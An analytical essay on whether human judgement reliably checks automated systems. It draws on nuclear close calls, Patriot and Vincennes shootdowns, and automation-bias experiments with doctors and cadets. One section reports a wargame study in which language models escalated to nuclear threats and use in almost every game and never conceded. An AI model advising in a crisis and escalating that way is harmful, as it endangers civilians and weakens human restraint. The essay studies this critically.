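The same holds for estimates of yearly risk. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has tried to estimate the rough odds of nuclear war, calls 10% a year "almost surely too high". At that rate, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 4,600. But the chance is 45% at a yearly risk of 1%, and 92% at a yearly risk of 0.1%. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favour the 0.1% estimate over the 1% estimate by only about two to one, although the two risks differ tenfold.

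These calculations also assume that someone would be around to do them whether or not a war had happened. If an all-out war would have killed most of the people who might have written its history, historians will nearly always look back on a record without one, which makes that record weaker evidence. This concern matters less for a limited war, which many historians would have survived.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the record of known close calls is also biased and incomplete because governments classify the evidence, and that a better list could set only a lower bound on the risk. There is no comparison group either, so measuring how much difference Petrov made would require knowing what his colleagues would have done if they had seen the same screens.

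### Doubting the warning and refusing the order

Petrov and Arkhipov both doubted the facts. Petrov thought that the missiles weren't there, and in Ketov's account Arkhipov saw that the planes were signalling rather than attacking. Neither is known to have believed that the rules justified a nuclear strike and refused to take part anyway. A second sensor or a working radio could in principle have raised the same doubts, but could not have replaced a person's conscience. Anyone who wants human review in automated systems for moral reasons therefore needs evidence that people do refuse on moral grounds.

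Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) is the best-known argument that human restraint has helped prevent nuclear war, at least among national leaders. Tannenwald argues that a norm against the first use of nuclear weapons developed after 1945, and that it held American leaders back even in wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. Fear of retaliation by the enemy cannot fully explain that restraint. But leaders may also have had practical reasons, including the risk of drawing in the Soviet Union and a shortage of suitable targets. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, distinguishes the taboo from the fear of nuclear war itself. It holds that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible, and that breaking the taboo would also have consequences beyond the destruction.

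Survey experiments suggest that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is mostly practical. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory and asked whether they would prefer to destroy it with nuclear or conventional weapons. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described an imaginary war in which the alternative to a nuclear strike was an invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans. More than half of the respondents preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians.

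The surveys weaken the idea that almost anyone in the chain of command would recoil from using a weapon simply because it is nuclear. They don't refute Tannenwald's evidence, because that evidence is about national leaders, and survey respondents are not leaders and know that nobody will die as a result of their answers.

Better evidence exists on how people respond to orders to kill, though none of it involves nuclear weapons. In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted. More dropped out or slipped away after the shooting started, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those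 assigned to shoot kept going. They killed about 1,500 people. Browning attributes much of this to conformity, since a man who stepped out was leaving the killing to his comrades.

During the Moscow coup of August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance and a large crowd of unarmed civilians had gathered outside. The KGB's elite Alpha unit was supposed to lead the assault, but it never attacked, and parts of the army also held back. Officers later said they had been unwilling to cause a massacre, though once the coup had collapsed, everyone involved had an incentive to remember having refused. The officers also had reason to doubt that the plotters were legally in charge and that the coup would succeed.

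Commanders do sometimes refuse orders, and refusal seems to come more easily when they can see the people they would kill, have hours to talk to each other and doubt the authority behind the order. A missile silo crew that receives a valid order has none of these advantages. The crew is far from the victims, has rehearsed the procedure many times and has only minutes to carry it out.

Human judgement has therefore corrected dangerous factual mistakes, and on B-59 it may have prevented a nuclear explosion. There is little evidence that conscience has stopped a nuclear war. People might well refuse an order to start one, but neither of the two famous cases tested whether they would.

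### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, looked for something like the nuclear taboo in language models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

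On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side responsible was told that it had been an accident.

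Accounts of the study differ on what its most quoted figure, 95%, measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats, but the same page quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes, occurred in 95% of games. The paper gives 95% for both. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95%. Twenty of the 21 games (95%) reached the level that Payne labels tactical use. In the remaining game, which GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

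"Use" is slightly too strong a word for that level, because a side could reach it without detonating anything. Payne gave every action a score hidden from the models and counted anything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A nuclear strike on a military target scores 450, but a threat to destroy cities scores 850 and a final warning scores 950. Payne mentions only three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, so the correction is probably small. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), says that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games.

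The models behaved differently from one another. The percentages below are shares of each model's own games.

| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because accidents pushed lesser actions up to the maximum. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, where permanent defeat was visibly close.

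No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 18% of nuclear attacks by one count in the paper, and 14% by another.

Payne concludes that the models treated all-out nuclear war as the limit, whereas the human taboo covers any nuclear use. They mostly discussed battlefield nuclear weapons as instruments and expressed no horror at them, though GPT-5.2 tried to avoid striking cities. Payne offers two explanations. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because the only crises available for study ended without nuclear use. Games between machines cannot resolve this survivorship problem.

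The design of the games also favoured escalation, because the scoring rewarded whoever escalated further. One briefing told the models that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have taken its instructions at face value. Payne replies that models with identical briefings behaved very differently, so the briefings can't be the whole explanation. This is a fair point about the differences between the models, but the briefings could still explain why the rate was high in all three. The deadline effect is also uncertain, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different stakes.

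### Panda and Reddie's objections

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise the study's design but object to how commentators have interpreted it. Both work on wargames, which they describe as a way of studying human judgement under pressure. Players bring their professional habits and fears to the game, and the discussion afterwards reveals why they acted as they did. Games between language models produce data about language models, and Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat that data as evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

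Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence depends on sounding willing to use nuclear weapons. Officials voice more of their doubts in private discussions, which probably never reach the training data. Panda and Reddie admit that this is informed speculation, since it is hard to trace why a model acted as it did.

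They seem to have misread Payne's paper when they credit it with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, makes models prone to escalate. Payne suggests nearly the opposite, that this training may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline overcame that reluctance.

The category-error objection is convincing against anyone who uses these games to predict what presidents will do. It is weaker if the question is whether a language model would discourage escalation when advising in a crisis, because that question is about the model's own behaviour. Skewed training data would explain that behaviour without making it safer. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, a model trained on more writing about restraint and war termination should escalate less in the same games, which researchers could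 test.

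## Air defence crews and human control of weapons

Unlike officers at missile-warning centres, who could only report an attack or prepare for one, air defence crews can fire. They may have a minute or less to decide whether an object on their screen is an enemy missile or a harmless aircraft. People had the authority to stop the weapon in three mistaken shootdowns. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet in 2003.

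### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Army psychologist John Hawley describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop".

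The firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, shooting at the wrong object would have been a minor concern. Patriot covers a lower and much busier part of the sky, where many of the objects are friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but it changed the policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 that it was relying on automation too much. Over the following years, the Army trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced people.

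### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

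The computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio device that answers with a code, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the jet, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.

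The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little information besides the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

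Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, since the battery was its apparent target. But friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot hit two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The error rate per sortie was very low, but two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

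After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a pause. Hawley says batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready status.

The pause failed on 2 April, when a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile near the false track but hit a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

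The official summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. Hawley's account is more convincing on the final step because it explains how an order to get ready became an order to fire, whereas the summary does not explain how the operators were fooled. In both accounts, the second look added no independent evidence, and several screens showed the same mistake, as in the missile alarms of 1979.

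Investigators mostly declined to blame the crews. Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). But an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, saying he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command later said nobody would face discipline.

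Those who trained the crews were also responsible. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably, much as Bainbridge did in 1983.

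The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The Army later added checks to its firing procedure and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that operators in tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

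### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. They killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

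The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with missile control, recorded the flight accurately. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. The airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight and sent only a civilian IFF code. The crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the captain heard that it was descending towards the ship.

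The first mistake came when an operator linked the airliner to a military IFF code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so it may still have been querying the airport after the airliner had left. From then on, the crew treated the airliner as an F-14. One officer stood up to suggest that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew did not change the identification.

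The crew's memories of the last two minutes differ sharply from the recordings.

| Crew member | What they recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Air controller | 7,700 feet when the aircraft was 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet |
| Radio operator | 7,800 feet and 450 knots, before the final warning | No altitude of 7,800 feet until after the missiles hit |
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, around the time of launch | 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots |

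Navy medical experts attributed the errors to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever does not fit. The Navy historian Samuel Cox, in *The Fog of War* (2018), gives a more mechanical explanation. The airliner was first labelled track 4474, but Aegis switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. The old number was then reassigned to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

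The investigation's timeline supports Cox on the speed. Less than two minutes before the launch, a console on the Vincennes briefly displayed track 4474 at 448 knots, close to the speed that two crew members remembered and much faster than the airliner. Stress is still needed to explain why nobody caught the mix-up. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have read the correct altitude on his console, but he relied on his colleagues' reports. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

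Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The delay lasted more than a minute, during which the reports reaching him became less accurate. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings, but Cox notes that none went out on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was busy talking to controllers.

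Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the error was unlikely to have determined the decision, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and this one was flying straight at the ship without answering. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, Commander David Carlson saw the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its better radar gave its crew better information. Carlson's judgement suggests that correct data could have led to a different decision, but the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

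### Trusting the wrong source

The crew in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong. Telling operators to be more sceptical of their computers might have prevented that, but it would not have saved Flight 655, because the Vincennes crew acted against correct data on their display.

The Vincennes crew did not knowingly overrule Aegis. Crowe told the defense secretary that the system could not identify types of aircraft and that this was a job for people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), however, states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The system did have an accurate altitude, which the crew failed to use. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to look for this information elsewhere.

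Air defence crews still misidentify aircraft despite better equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 returning from a mission in Yemen for an incoming missile and shot it down, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Nobody died, but the ship also narrowly missed a second jet, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

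### Testing West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are especially prone to automation bias. They repeated an experiment from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. In that survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

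In May 2025, researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

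The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. This group came from all nine countries, so it does not represent the American public. The results below are for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
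| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as the study defines it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people trust AI appropriately, though they say the study cannot prove this.

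The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. About half of the recommendations were correct, so if cadets had rejected correct advice in 44% of all rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, the measure includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it does not show that cadets distrust good advice nearly half the time.

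It is also unclear whether the cadets judged the advice better. They changed their answers less often, whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and this alone would make them less likely to follow bad advice. They also had good reason to be confident, because they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. This was sensible, although in this experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

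The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in between. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The task measured errors of commission but not omission, because nobody had to notice a threat that the AI had missed. It also lacked the danger and the colleagues shouting reports, both of which mattered on the Vincennes. Civilian experiments on automation bias give a fuller picture of when people follow bad advice, but they cannot easily reproduce combat either.

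### What governments require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", a word American officials have described as deliberately flexible, and it does not require a human to approve each shot. The US military must follow the directive, but the Pentagon can change it.

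The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against very fast or very numerous attacks. Much of what Patriot and Aegis do falls under this exemption, so the extra review does not apply to the kind of system most relevant here.

Other parts of the directive are specific enough to test. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator, which amounts to deferral. Operators must also be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. A Patriot battery that fires when an officer means only to ready it would probably not meet that standard.

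Hawley describes an older American requirement for "positive human control" that nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if a person was at the controls, however poorly trained.

International commitments are vaguer still. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under the declaration, they should train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding and sets no standard for success. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was also non-binding and did not cover the warning systems that inform such a decision.

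Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a binding rule that humans must be "involved" would not have prevented any of the shootdowns described here.

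That same month, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A provisional UN text from May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible. The existing laws of war bind states and prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, but they do not specify how much of a decision a person must make.

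A testable rule would set limits on both kinds of error. For example, crews in a simulator could face a mix of missiles and friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified as threats, with the information and time they would have in combat. The rule would state how many of the aircraft they must spare and how many of the missiles they must stop. The tests would need to include unfamiliar situations, where Hawley saw Patriot crews repeat the mistakes of 2003.

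## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight-simulator experiment that, unlike the West Point study, measured errors of omission as well as commission. Later researchers have mostly tested doctors, whose mistakes have more serious consequences and who should be less likely to accept bad advice.

### Missed events and false instructions

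Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

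Of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka reported in *Automation*, an account of the project for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

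The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The aided students' score was close to the aid's own reliability of 88%, as one would expect if they mostly followed its advice. Taking the aid away would have prevented the missed events but caused a larger number of other mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) said the difference in missed events between the two groups should cause alarm about modern cockpits.

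Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both kinds of error through attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, and the part of the screen covered by a usually reliable aid seems the safest to neglect. Each time neglect does no harm, the habit gets stronger, and the person then misses whatever the aid misses. People can also follow a wrong instruction because they don't check the gauges, check them but discount what they see, or look at the right gauge without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

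Skitka's tracking results fit this account less well. If the aid had freed students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They may instead have felt less responsible for the gauges. Students who said the aid had taken over that responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

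| Radiologists' experience | Chose the correct category when the suggestion was right | Chose the correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. It is hard to say how many of these errors the suggestions caused, because the radiologists never read the images without one and might have misread some of the 12 anyway. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a reason for further research rather than as proof.

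*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

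Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

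In both experiments, the advice was wrong in some cases, but the system's overall reliability stayed much the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, describes a system that deteriorated. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50%, and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, as Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

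Neely stresses that the physicians did not reliably override the AI even in the last block. Yet if the AI was wrong every time, each correct answer in that block came from a physician who had rejected its advice, so they rejected it more often than not. Most of them still failed to draw the more useful conclusion that the AI was broken and they should stop consulting it. A reviewer sees one case at a time and may blame each disagreement on bad luck. The researchers suggest that the hospital, which can compare thousands of cases, should do the monitoring.

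The study has some limits. It tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, which may have made the sounds harder to judge with or without an AI.

### Wrong advice from any source

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor may go wrong in the same way after hearing a mistaken diagnosis from a respected colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias.

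This is a good objection to the Qazi trial, which compared wrong advice from an AI with right advice from the same AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give some doctors the same wrong advice under a human colleague's name. Suppose the planted errors lower doctors' scores by 14 points when doctors think they come from ChatGPT. If the errors also lower scores by 14 points under a colleague's name, doctors are no more swayed by ChatGPT than by a colleague. If they lower scores by only 5 points, the other 9 are due to the ChatGPT label. The trial would also need a group with no advice, because part of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the control group rather than bad advice harming the other group.

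In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova made nearly this comparison with people who were not experts. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. When students could adjust the estimates, they changed the model's less than the human ones. This suggests that the label does matter, at least for numerical predictions, which people may reasonably expect a model to do well.

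The objection matters more for choosing remedies than for deciding whether the problem is real. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. But if the cause is a general tendency to settle on the first plausible answer, warning doctors only about AI will not help much, and second opinions from people need the same safeguards as advice from machines.

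### Reviewers who reject good advice

A reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

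According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and clinical experience may make them more resistant. That could explain the result, but the physicians in this trial also had to write their own prompts for GPT-4. Some may not have prompted it well enough to get the answer it gave the researchers.

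Sele and Chugunova's students saw every recommendation they asked for, so the same excuse does not apply to them. Allowing them to adjust the estimates made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm and more confident in their predictions, but it also made those predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they made smaller changes.

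The students had little chance of doing better. They knew nothing about each person beyond a short profile, and they got no feedback to show them which estimates to distrust. A reviewer who could read a case file or make phone calls might have found the large errors. The experiment is still a fair model of many real review jobs, in which the reviewer sees only a summary, a score and a box for changing the score.

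Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education specialists to review recommended grades for the same student work. The only difference was whether the specialists were told that an AI or a human grader had proposed the grades. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that the gap in fairness was 22% larger among those who thought they were supervising an AI. According to Parker, the specialists were more willing to raise a grade that seemed too harsh when they believed a machine had given it, but tended to respect a human grader's severity.

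Here the AI label made people less deferential, which seems at odds with the paper's title about errors that experts miss. The two are compatible, since a reviewer can overcorrect harsh grades while letting lenient ones through. The experiment establishes that experts reviewed identical grades differently because of who they thought had given them, which counts against the view that the source never matters.

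### When a check lowers accuracy

Some arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a machine is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

For review to improve accuracy when the machine is 90% accurate, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the machine is 99% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects half of that machine's errors still lowers accuracy if they spoil more than about one right answer in 200.

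In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists reached the correct category 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and departed from it 17.7% of the time when the suggestion was right. By the formula above, they would improve on a system that was less than about 72% accurate. The inexperienced radiologists would improve only on one that was less than about 49% accurate. This assumes that the rates stay the same as the system gets better and that every mistake is equally bad, but in cancer screening a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

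Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at knowing when to overrule a machine.

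"Whichever was better" is a demanding standard. The combinations comfortably beat people working alone, which is the comparison that matters to a clinic that doesn't intend to let software decide. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023. As AI systems improve, they overtake people at more tasks, and a reviewer has to be better at telling good advice from bad to be useful.

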